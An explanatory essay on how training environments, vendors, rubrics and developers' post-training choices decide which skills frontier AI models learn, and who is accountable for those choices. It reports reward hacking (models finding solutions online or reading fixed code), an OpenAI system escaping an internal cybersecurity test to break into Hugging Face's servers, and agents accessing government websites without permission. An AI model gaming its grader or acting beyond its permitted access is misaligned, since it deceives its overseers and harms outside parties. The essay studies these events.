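# Who decides which skills frontier AI models are trained on, and who answers for it

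## How bought training environments shape what a model can do

Developers train frontier AI models in stages. A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Post-training then teaches it to carry out tasks and behave in chosen ways. Much of post-training now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a high score. The current wave of this work began with OpenAI's o1 model, which was trained on mathematics and coding problems, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for the newsletter of Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. Developers have since added office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and editing spreadsheets.

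A training environment is the simulated setting where a model practices, together with the actions it can take there. Developers build some environments themselves and buy others from outside vendors. Their choice of what to build or buy also determines what the model gets good at first. That makes the choice a capability priority, even if nobody at the company describes it that way.

These choices may matter a good deal. *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, credits post-training with the entire difference between successive releases that share a base model, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. This is an outside interpretation, not a statement by Anthropic.

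### From an order to a trained model

A developer whose model handles spreadsheets badly can ask a vendor for a copy of a spreadsheet program, with sample workbooks and a defined set of actions, such as clicking on cells or typing formulas. The vendor also supplies tasks, each with an instruction and a grader, which is the test, program or model that scores an attempt. In an example from Barber and Denain, the instruction is to make a pivot table of revenue by region from raw data, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. A single copy of Excel might support hundreds of such tasks. Coding environments more often hold just one task each, because setting up a snapshot of a code repository costs relatively little. People in the trade use these terms loosely, and some call the program, tasks and graders together an environment.

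A program can check a pivot table against the right answer, but it can't check a slide deck that way. ChinaTalk reports that for work like slide decks, vendors often hire experts, such as management consultants or professional designers, to write a rubric, a list of criteria the grader uses to mark each attempt. The model is then trained to produce what those experts consider a good slide. Coding tasks depend more on having suitable source material, so vendors spend heavily on companies' code repositories. The repositories' histories contain both bugs and the engineers' fixes, so a vendor can give the model the broken version and test whether it can fix the bug.

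Developers can license ready-made datasets and environments instead of commissioning their own. Scale AI, a large data vendor, offers them in a catalogue called *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, which includes recordings of professionals using office software at work. Scale AI selects tasks that leading models still fail. Vendors license such off-the-shelf products to several developers and charge several times more for exclusive access.

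Vendors often don't know how customers use their environments after delivery. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers use them for reinforcement learning and how much to produce example answers for the model in training to copy. For spreadsheets, however, an academic team has published the whole process in *Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026). The team built its own environment around the real Microsoft Excel and trained a small open model with 4 billion parameters in it. It collected 18,855 discussion threads from a public Excel help forum. Coding agents turned the threads into tasks, each with a starting workbook and a correct final one, and 5,928 tasks passed automatic checks.

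The grader in this environment recalculates the edited workbook in Excel, rounds the numbers to two decimal places, and compares the cells that matter for the task with the correct version. The model earns a reward of 1 if all of those cells match and 0 otherwise. It made 16 attempts at each of 64 tasks in every training step, and roughly 61,000 attempts over all 60 steps, which took about 40 hours. Commercial runs are far larger. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a figure of more than 100 million attempts in four weeks for Reflection's Beam, a model whose trained parameters anyone may download.

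### How the scores become learning

Chi and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares a model's attempts at the same task. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) sets out GRPO's arithmetic for tasks with right-or-wrong rewards.

Suppose the model attempts the pivot table task eight times, with two successes that each earn a reward of 1 and six failures that earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25. The training procedure subtracts this mean from each reward, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the steps in the failures less likely. Standard GRPO also divides the scores by their standard deviation, here about 0.43, which gives roughly +1.73 and −0.58. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division. Dividing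 changes the relative weight of easy and hard tasks, but both versions reinforce the same two attempts.

If all 8 attempts fail, the mean is 0 and every attempt scores 0 − 0 = 0. If all 8 succeed, the mean is 1 and every attempt scores 1 − 1 = 0. In either case, the model learns nothing from the task. The table gives the scores before any division. Its last column follows from Bay and Yearick's formula for the strength of the update, *k*(*G* − *k*)/*G*², where *k* is the number of successes in *G* attempts.

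| Successes in 8 attempts | Mean reward | Score of a success | Score of a failure | Strength of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |

Groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail produce no learning, and they are common. If a model solves a task with probability *p*, the chance that 8 attempts all have the same result is *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸. That is less than 1% for a task the model solves half the time, but about 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would produce no learning.

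The procedure also has no information beyond the grader's scores, so if the model gets a high score by cheating, training reinforces the cheating. Barber and Denain's interviewees called this reward hacking and consistently named resistance to it as the most important sign of a training environment's quality. One interviewee described models that look up a solution online or read later versions of a code repository, where the bug is already fixed.

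### Choosing tasks and filtering them

The arithmetic gives developers and vendors a strong reason to sort tasks by difficulty before training. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Large numbers of attempts help because a model with a 2% success rate on a task has only about a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in 8 attempts, compared with 73% in 64 and 92% in 128. One interviewee suggested keeping some tasks that the model always fails, since it may start to solve them later in the run, and dropping tasks once it succeeds in about 70% of attempts.

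Published filters remove many of the available environments and tasks. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) began with 14,399 environments for command-line work and kept about 3,500. It used another model, GPT-5.4, to judge the quality of each environment against rubrics, then discarded those that a capable reference agent could not solve. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports training on 30,509 distinct tasks out of more than 2 million available, or about 1.5%.

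Filtering tasks by success rate is meant to make training more efficient, but it also affects what a model learns, as does the initial choice of tasks. If a developer buys thousands of tax accounting tasks and its model fails nearly all of them, the filter removes most of them, and the model practises something else until somebody writes easier ones. The model gets the most practice at skills it already partly has, and less in fields where nobody can write a reliable grader. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes how Xiaomi's team used success rates to remove tasks with unreliable marking as well as tasks that were too simple.

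All this determines the training mix, which is the share of post-training that each kind of task receives, whether measured in tasks, money or computing power. A mix can be simple to describe. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists two mixes for a language model in one table, each with about 260,000 prompts divided into code, mathematics, agentic tool use, instruction following, reasoning and knowledge. The main difference is that the mix for the "thinking" version of the model has harder mathematics problems.

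How closely a model's skills follow its training mix is less certain. On SpreadsheetBench, a public test of 912 tasks, Chi and colleagues raised their model's success rate from 12.0% to 23.4%. Better tools and instructions brought it to 19.3% before any training, and reinforcement learning added the last 4.1 percentage points. The team then tried the model on professional tasks, although its training data came only from general questions on the help forum. Success on beginners' finance tasks rose from 15.6% to 29.3%, while human resources went from 0.5% to 3.2% and real estate stayed at 1.1%. The real estate figure is weak evidence because the model solved only about one of the 89 tasks both before and after. Overall, the model's skills carried over unevenly to work it had not practised.

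Industry accounts differ on how much training on one kind of task improves a model at others. Xiaomi's team reports that reinforcement learning on coding tasks also improved its model on other kinds of task. One vendor's founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities. Chetan Rane, who runs Scale AI's products for agents and training environments, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that some generalisation happens but that it has "fundamental limitations" (*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, 2026). These accounts suggest that whoever controls the training mix can influence where a model improves most, but only imprecisely, because the improvement is not confined to those areas.

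### How far training has moved to environments

In early 2026, Barber and Denain published a useful study of a trade that works mostly in private. They gathered the views of 18 people at environment startups, younger AI developers and established frontier companies, nine through calls and nine in writing. Four more people checked the findings but contributed none. The interviewees expected coding and office workflows to be the main focus in the near future, and some thought demand for mathematics was shrinking.

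The eighteen insiders interviewed can explain what a good task looks like and why a grader fails, but their answers cannot be used to calculate market shares. The article often attributes a point to "one founder" or "multiple interviewees" without a count, and readers cannot identify the speakers. Founders of environment companies also have a commercial interest in the growth they forecast. Epoch AI notes that the views are the authors' own.

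Rane told Kantrowitz in February 2026 that more than half of Scale AI's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. In an undated announcement of its environment products, Scale AI said that "nearly half" of its new data training projects involve reinforcement learning environments. The second figure is narrower, since it counts only new projects and only those that use environments. Both figures come from a company describing its own growing line of business. But Scale AI's customers include Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple, and a doubling in six months would still be a large increase if the company had rounded somewhat in its own favour.

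Neither figure shows what share of its environments a developer buys. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing", as developers set up their own data teams to avoid paying the vendor's margin and to keep their priorities secret. The Avalon-M1 team built most of the 147 environments it trained in and took others from public releases. The growing use of environments is therefore better documented than any growth in buying them, and the bought portion may shrink at some companies while the total grows.

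### Why outsiders have a stake in the order

Rane also observed that developers have begun to diverge, with some focusing on coding, others on business customers and others on consumers. Their models will therefore gain skills in different orders, and the order affects people who have no part in deciding it.

The effect of these purchases is clearest in employment. One founder in Barber and Denain's study expected training on office workflows to grow quickly because AI companies favour what is "valuable and what is quantifiable". If that is right, models will train early on paid work whose results a program can check, such as bookkeeping entries and sales reports. People who do this work will have less time to adjust than people whose work is harder to check, regardless of which group needs more time. If the companies bought different environments, other workers would have to adjust first.

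Misuse is another concern, because practice that teaches a model a useful skill can also teach it a dangerous one. ChinaTalk's writers point out that coding environments also help a model to find and exploit security flaws, and that biology environments could improve its ability to design weapons. They raise these as possibilities and do not measure the effect of any particular environment. Vendors recognise the problem to some degree. Scale AI's catalogue includes a set of hacking tasks for measuring a model's offensive ability before release, which is restricted to "qualified organizations".

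In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea differential technological development. He argued that even where people cannot stop a technology, they may be able to influence the order in which technologies arrive, and that they should try to delay the dangerous ones and hasten those that protect against them. For a training mix, this would mean teaching models to repair software flaws or check other models' work before teaching them skills that mainly help attackers. The idea has limits here, because tasks that teach a model to find flaws help both defenders and attackers, and one developer's restraint gains little time if a competitor buys the tasks it declined. Still, it gives outsiders a reason to care about the order in which models learn skills, as well as how capable they eventually become.

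### What accountability means

If outsiders have a stake, it matters whether anyone must answer to them. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability narrowly enough for an observer to check whether it exists, though the word is often used as general praise for a well-run organisation. He describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a person or a body such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like a ruined reputation. They need not follow in every case, but if no consequences are possible, the actor is merely providing information.

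Bovens wrote about European public institutions, but the test also works for companies. A vendor is accountable to its customers in roughly this way, because a developer can ask how the vendor checked its graders, reject a poor batch of tasks and buy elsewhere next time. But the developer is a private forum. It judges whether the tasks improve the model and has no particular reason to ask whether the public would want the model to learn them.

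Responsibility differs from accountability. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a mechanism from accountability as a virtue, which comes close to responsibility in the sense of a willingness to act fairly and openly. A researcher who thinks hard about the social effects of a training mix is responsible in that sense, but is not accountable for the choice unless some forum can question and judge it.

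Transparency is not enough for accountability either. If a developer posted its full training mix online, the bodies that might hold it to account would have the information they need, which Bovens treats as an important precondition. But no particular body would have to examine the mix, and the developer would not have to defend it.

Control is broader than accountability. It covers every means of directing conduct, including orders, laws and financial incentives, many of which involve no explanation to anyone. A customer whose spending leads a developer to favour coding has some control over the training mix but doesn't have to explain it to anyone. Effective control is the power to change what a model trains on, regardless of who holds the formal authority.

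It can be hard to tell who effectively controls a training mix, because many people shape it. An expert writes the rubric, a vendor decides which tasks to offer, a researcher sets the difficulty filter and an executive approves the budget. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and describes several ways for a forum to deal with it. The forum can hold the whole organisation or its head to account, which avoids tracing each contribution. It can also judge individuals by what each of them did, which Bovens considers fairer, but then it has to find out who made the choice.

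## The view that developers' post-training teams decide

On this view, the developer's own post-training team has effective control over the training mix, because other people's work reaches the model only through that team. Vendors can propose tasks and experts can write rubrics, but the team can leave all of it out of the next run.

### What happens after a purchase

The post-training team influences the work before a vendor delivers anything, because it decides which weakness to work on and writes the order. Some developers also tell vendors how to build environments. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) say Anthropic is often the first customer of new environment companies and sometimes advises them on construction. They believe it works with more than a dozen such companies and requires them to follow set technical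 frameworks in most fields.

After delivery, the team can reject tasks, filter the rest by success rate and decide how much practice each kind gets. These steps can affect the training mix more than the purchase did. Suppose a developer buys 5,000 accounting tasks and 5,000 coding tasks. Its team filters them down to 1,000 accounting tasks and 4,000 coding tasks, then runs 16 attempts at each accounting task and 64 at each coding task. Accounting gets 16,000 attempts and coding gets 256,000, or 94% of the total. Someone who saw only the invoices would wrongly conclude that the developer gave the two skills equal priority.

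The costs also suggest that developers make much of the decision after buying a task. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at between $200 and $2,000, while Mechanize, a vendor of coding environments, estimates that training on one task uses about $2,400 of computing power. Mechanize has a commercial reason to argue that cheap tasks waste expensive computing, so its estimate calls for some caution. If it is roughly right, developers usually spend more on training on a task than on buying it. Vendors have no say in how developers allocate that computing power.

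The team can also use what it buys in ways the vendor never learns about, such as testing a model instead of training it. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers behind the frontier tend to have models copy good examples, because very large reinforcement learning runs are hard to set up. According to Kourabi and Patel, developers also reuse environments for later models and feed the records of old attempts back into other stages of training. A copy of a shopping website ordered for one product can therefore influence models that didn't exist when the vendor delivered it.

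### Building in-house and keeping priorities secret

Developers are also taking over some of the vendors' work. Barber and Denain point to job advertisements from xAI and Anthropic for people to build environments. Doing this work in-house saves developers money, keeps their priorities secret, and lets them use their own expertise. In some fields, such as AI research, their staff know the work better than any outside firm. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own team to produce human data, and that its contractors work through an internal platform called Feather. xAI has hired its own tutors for its models since it launched.

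Secrecy matters because an order for training tasks reveals what a developer thinks its model does badly and perhaps what it plans to sell next. Scale AI's recent history suggests that developers take this risk seriously. It was one of the largest data contractors, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024, until Meta absorbed most of the company. According to Kourabi and Patel, several developers then mostly stopped buying from Scale AI to keep Meta from seeing which data they wanted most. But Kantrowitz still listed Google DeepMind among Scale AI's customers in February 2026.

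This secrecy supports the view that developers make the choice. If they all bought whatever vendors offered, their orders would reveal little and they would have less reason to hide them. Secrecy also weakens accountability, because a developer that hides its priorities from competitors also hides them from legislators and the public.

Neither account measures how much work has moved in-house. Barber and Denain's remark about the trend comes from one founder, and Kourabi and Patel often present what they say about particular companies as belief. A shift toward in-house work is plausible, but a developer could build more of its own environments and still depend on vendors for the fields it knows least.

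### Developers are choosing different skills

Chetan Rane of Scale AI described to Kantrowitz a recent split among developers between coding, business and consumer work. A year earlier, Rane recalled, all developers were "trying to build basic intelligence" and keep up with one another. Kantrowitz expects the split to produce models with different strengths, so that one might be very good at accounting and another at booking concert tickets.

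The divergence is useful evidence because developers can license many of the same off-the-shelf environments and hire experts through the same agencies. If supply determined the training mix, the developers' models should be growing more alike. Rane sees only what customers order from his own company, but he deals with several developers and can compare them as few outsiders can.

In biology, for example, Kourabi and Patel describe OpenAI as working on early discovery, using systems that propose changes to laboratory protocols, receive the results and try again. Anthropic has concentrated on the later stages of drug development, where its model helps with trials, documentation and approval. Both companies have partnerships with drug makers, so they had similar opportunities but chose different parts of the problem. Kourabi and Patel think the two may eventually converge.

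The differences between developers make it unlikely that models must learn skills in one particular order for technical reasons. But those differences alone do not show that anyone inside these companies chose freely, since each developer may be following different customers.

### Researchers, product heads and executives

Saying that "the developer" decides leaves open who decides within it. At Google DeepMind, researchers seem to have considerable freedom. Kourabi and Patel call its purchasing "rather decentralized" and report that researchers in different teams and programmes have driven it. These researchers have mostly wanted environments for coding and computer use, particularly for machine learning work, which is perhaps unsurprising given that it resembles their own jobs.

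Google's product managers can see how hundreds of millions of people use Docs, Sheets and Maps, which would be a good guide to the office tasks a model should practise. Kourabi and Patel expect Google to use this knowledge in training eventually, but they attribute the delay partly to internal politics. A product division can evidently know a lot about a skill without being able to make it a training priority.

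At OpenAI, the demand for tasks comes from several programmes. The company bought hundreds of copied websites, often at about $20,000 each, to train an agent that carries out tasks online. It used large amounts of mathematics and coding data for a model that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI then combines data from across its programmes to train other models. In such a system, researchers may choose the individual tasks, but whoever decides which programmes exist largely determines the mix of tasks.

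### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI's executives made one such decision in public. On a company livestream in October 2025, they set deadlines of September 2026 for an AI system at the level of a research intern and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher. The Information attributes the dates to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, while eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* attributes them to Sam Altman, its chief executive.

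OpenAI set a capability priority when it decided that its models should become good at AI research by a certain date. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reports that the company made the project its "North Star" for the next few years and brought together its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). A researcher who wanted to use the same staff and computing power for, say, medical record-keeping would have to argue against a goal that the chief executive had announced publicly.

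OpenAI defines its target, the intern, as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. Post-training teams still have a good deal to decide when they turn that definition into training environments. They could have the model repair failed training runs, reproduce published experiments or test whether another model behaves safely, and each choice would produce somewhat different research skills.

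In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". Publishing a date gives outsiders something to check, which they lack for most training priorities. But OpenAI chose the goal, wrote the definition and judged the result. It can also decline to tell journalists why it wants an automated researcher before some other capability.

### The pauses of 2026

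Executives can also stop training. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI system escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it gave both developments as reasons for slowing down.

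Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. After the Hugging Face break-in, it had also stopped research-cluster jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, and it assessed each job before letting it resume. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the newly secured systems first, so for a time its security measures also affected which research went ahead.

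Anthropic took a similar step, pausing its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It disclosed this at the end of August. This pause comes closer to a choice among skills, because Anthropic sorted its environments by risk and stopped some of them.

Senior people at OpenAI defended its decision in public. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) quotes a post in which Altman wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety. According to 杨's article *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Altman, Pachocki and Mia Glaese, who is responsible for safety and alignment, all spoke to the press. OpenAI was also moving many researchers and much computing power to alignment and monitoring. The executives' statements suggest that the decision was made above individual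 research teams, but do not establish who made the final decision.

OpenAI's August pause had already lasted about two weeks when the company announced it, and Anthropic also reported its own pause afterwards. In September, OpenAI again paused the training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had accessed government websites without permission. Scripps News' *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed* quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI itself judges when it is confident enough. The public received an explanation each time but had no way to question or change the decision.

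### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A body inside the company might be able to question these teams if the public cannot. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to help balance the company's goals, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, the trust holds a special share that generally lets it elect and remove directors who together form a majority of the board. The share carries no vote on other matters that go to stockholders. Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on those matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

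The trust can therefore influence the training mix only through other people. If the trustees learned that Anthropic was training its next model heavily on hacking tasks and thought this unwise, they could not remove the tasks. They also could not dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They could replace directors, who could then press the chief executive to change the mix or appoint a new chief executive. Replacing directors is a serious sanction, but a clumsy way to settle a dispute about how heavily to weight one kind of task, and the trustees would first have to find out what the mix contained.

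Even the trust's majority on the board has weak points. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant in early October 2026. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. The post also notes that the agreement governing the trust was not public. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a news summary and so a weaker source than the filing, adds that under the new structure the seventh director needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

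The board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its current members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee would be a natural place to ask why a model is learning one skill before another. Anthropic's directors also have a legal duty to balance the interests of stockholders, the interests of people "materially affected by our conduct", and the public benefit. A bookkeeper whose work the model learns early might well be one of those people, but the directors decide how much weight to give her interests.

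The filing's cover does not mention training priorities, and the powers it gives the trust concern who sits on the board. Mowshowitz identifies the core business plan described further in as "closing the loop", meaning that Anthropic's models help to build better models, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. Investors therefore learn that Anthropic wants its models to become good at AI research, but they learn it as part of a business plan, not as a decision that the trustees have examined and approved.

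### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit at the top of OpenAI's structure, has more direct power over models. Its Safety and Security Committee can approve or refuse the release of a new system, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli*. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the method of training language models on human judgements of their answers, joined the committee in September 2026. He knows enough about post-training to ask its teams difficult questions.

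But by the time the committee decides whether to release a model, the teams have already chosen the tasks and used the computing power, and the model has the skills. The committee can refuse to release a model that is good at hacking, which may make teams more cautious next time, but that is different from deciding whether to train it on hacking at all.

OpenAI has extended some of its safety rules back into training. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra's rating as a critical cybersecurity risk requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also covers everything from training to deployment. Its section on research deals with containing models in sandboxes, closed systems that limit what a model can reach. Rules of this kind govern how safely a model practises, so a team could satisfy all of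 them and still devote the entire training mix to coding.

Accounts also differ on who does the checking below board level. ETV Bharat cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and described a group of research leaders for different risks, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, the people who assess the models work for the company that trains them.

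### How much freedom the teams have

A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that the teams choose much. They can usefully train only on tasks that can be graded and that pass the filter on success rates. On this account, mathematics and coding came first because they were the easiest subjects to grade, and different researchers would have started there too.

Competition narrows the choice further. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described the leading developers as "locked in a race" in an interview carried by WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She argued that each wants to develop AI responsibly, but that it is hard to trust them to do so with a competitor close behind. OpenAI presents the automated researcher as its own goal, for example, but Anthropic is pursuing much the same capability and cites the threat from rivals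 as a reason. Mowshowitz also reads Anthropic's filing as a refusal to slow down alone, apart from admitting outside evaluators. If no leading developer feels able to give up a skill, the executives who announce it as a priority may be deciding little more than when to pursue it.

Training a skill does require a grader, but developers can pay experts to write rubrics where a program cannot check the work. Kourabi and Patel report growing spending on photography, music and design. Biology is harder still, because one experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours, whereas a model can attempt a coding task 64 times for very little. Some developers are paying for biology anyway. Skills that are easy to check are much cheaper to teach, but developers still decide which of the expensive ones are worth the money.

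Developers still choose which skills to train when they face competition. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, it said the model's offensive hacking skills were "by design, below what our pipeline can produce". Moonshot may have left hacking tasks out of the training mix or weakened the skill afterwards, but either way it chose a lower level of ability than it could have reached. It intends to raise that level over time because it thinks defenders need the same skills.

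These examples suggest that developers as companies decide, more than their post-training teams do. Executives announced the automated researcher and defended the pauses, while the teams seem to have most freedom in choosing tasks, filters and weights within goals set by others. The examples of restraint are also modest. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training for weeks after serious incidents, and Moonshot held back one dangerous skill for a limited time. A developer would find it much harder to give up a profitable and apparently harmless skill, such as bookkeeping, for several years while its rivals taught it to their models.

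## The view that environment vendors decide

If a developer wants its model to do better legal work, someone has to define what that means by choosing the cases the model practises on, the documents in each file and the answers that earn full marks. When the developer buys its legal tasks from a vendor, the vendor and the experts it hires make most of these choices, so they have a fair claim to be the ones who decide what the model learns.

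The Atlantic has described one such case, a simulated wrongful-death lawsuit against an assisted-living facility, according to a summary by the American radio station WOWO. The case includes more than 100 invented documents, among them Medicaid records, internal correspondence and a death certificate. Whoever builds a case like this decides whether the model acts for the family or the facility, whether the file contains a letter that damages the client, and what the model should do about it. A model trained mainly to represent facilities would learn different habits from one trained mainly to represent families, and the developer could truthfully advertise either as better at law.

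### Experts and their rubrics

In a feature for The Verge (in Chinese, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, 2026), Josh Dzieza reports that AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down in detail what counts as doing a job well. Developers need experts for this because a program can't check legal advice the way it checks code.

Small choices in a rubric can change a model's behaviour in ways the rubric's author never intended. Suppose a rubric for letters of advice to tenants gives up to ten marks and takes one off for length. An attempt that includes a paragraph on where to find free legal help gets 8, and one that leaves it out gets 9. The mean is 8.5, so the training procedure scores the first attempt −0.5 and the second +0.5. Letters without the paragraph become more likely, though the lawyer who wrote the rubric may only have wanted shorter letters.

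This is a form of standard-setting. Courts, regulators and professional bodies usually publish the standards they set for lawyers or accountants, so people who disagree with a rule can find out who made it. A rubric may eventually affect the advice millions of people receive, but normally only the vendor and its customers read it.

Coding leaves room for the same kind of judgement. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass a task's tests but some make better engineering trade-offs, so somebody has to decide whether the grader should reward those. A vendor can also prescribe the method. In *Agent Training Corpus*, a demonstration by the large American data vendor Turing, an agent answers questions using linked records of sales deals, support tickets, software bugs and emails. Turing specifies the exact calls that a correct agent should make to each system and marks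 every step as a pass, partial pass or miss. An agent that found the right answer by another route would presumably lose marks.

Vendors advertise this influence. Invisible's sales page *Expert-built RL environments* says, "Reward design is too consequential to automate", and offers customers experts to define the logic of tasks and design the rubrics. Invisible has an obvious interest in making reward design sound important, but the tenant example suggests that the claim has some merit.

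### Cirrus Sleep

Turing has also invented a pillow company, Cirrus Sleep, whose staff have salaries, personal lives and performance reviews. According to Turing's announcement, *Introducing CEO Bench* (Weichsel, 2026), more than 1,100 files cover the company's complete first financial year, including its accounting, finance and contracts. WOWO adds that the files contain workplace disputes and office gossip, and that employees regularly burn out and rarely take time off, despite the company's emphasis on rest.

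Nobody outside Turing had a say in how Cirrus Sleep treats its staff. WOWO reports The Atlantic's concern that AI systems could inherit unhealthy norms from workplaces like this one. The norms would have to enter through the grader, because training doesn't reward a model for background details that no task touches. If every task is about reconciling accounts, the burnout probably has little effect. But if a task involves planning staffing for the end of the quarter, the expert's reference answer might have everyone working through the weekend because that is how Cirrus Sleep operates. A plan that protected people's holidays would then score lower, and training would discourage it.

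WOWO reports this as a concern, not a measured effect. Turing also presents Cirrus Sleep as a way to evaluate models, whereas WOWO describes it as an environment they practise in. Even if developers use it only for evaluation, its norms could still reach models indirectly, because developers often train models on whatever they do badly in tests.

It isn't obvious what Turing should have done instead. Many real companies have burnt-out staff, and customers pay for realism. A pillow company where everyone goes home at five would also reflect a choice about working life, and some buyers might find it less useful.

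### The firms and their prices

Some vendors started out supplying people. Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 as a recruitment platform that used AI interviews to match technology companies with engineers abroad. Mercor changed its business because so many AI developers asked it to find professionals to produce training data, according to 凤凰网's translation. It now claims that about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week. Surge AI works with more than a million labellers and experts and has contracts with most of the highest-valued frontier developers, according to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, a profile from the research arm of an investment firm.

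Other vendors are new and specialise in environments. Stanciuc reports in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (2026) that the start-up Plato raised $16 million to build simulated jobs for AI agents. Its backers include Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. The table combines these accounts with valuations from Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) and revenue figures from ChinaTalk and from Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026), which cites Forbes.

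| Vendor | Business | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | Data and environments from labellers and experts | $25 billion valuation in 2025 |
| Mercor | Data and environments from recruited professionals | $10 billion valuation in 2025; revenue later reached a rate of $2 billion a year |
| Turing | Datasets, environments, benchmarks and simulated companies | $2.2 billion valuation |
| Scale AI | Datasets and environments, including a ready-made catalogue | No comparable figure; Meta holds a stake |
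| AfterQuery | Training data and environments | Revenue of about $100 million a year |
| Plato | Simulated workplaces | Raised $16 million in October 2026 |

Barber and Denain found that contracts for environments and tasks often run to six or seven figures a quarter. One researcher at a younger AI developer had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000. Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, so at $1,000 per task, near the middle of that range, a $500,000 contract would buy 500 tasks. Especially complex software tasks occasionally cost $20,000 each, and one interviewee mentioned a price of around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack.

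One founder said customers pay the large vendors because they "have the guys", meaning that they can staff a project faster than a developer could hire. This gives vendors some influence over which fields developers can train models in. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* argues that models still struggle in fields with little written material, and that firms such as Mercor help developers enter them. Mercor's experts range from interventional radiologists to corporate lawyers. If no vendor has recruited experts in a trade, a developer that wants its model to learn that trade will have to wait or find them itself.

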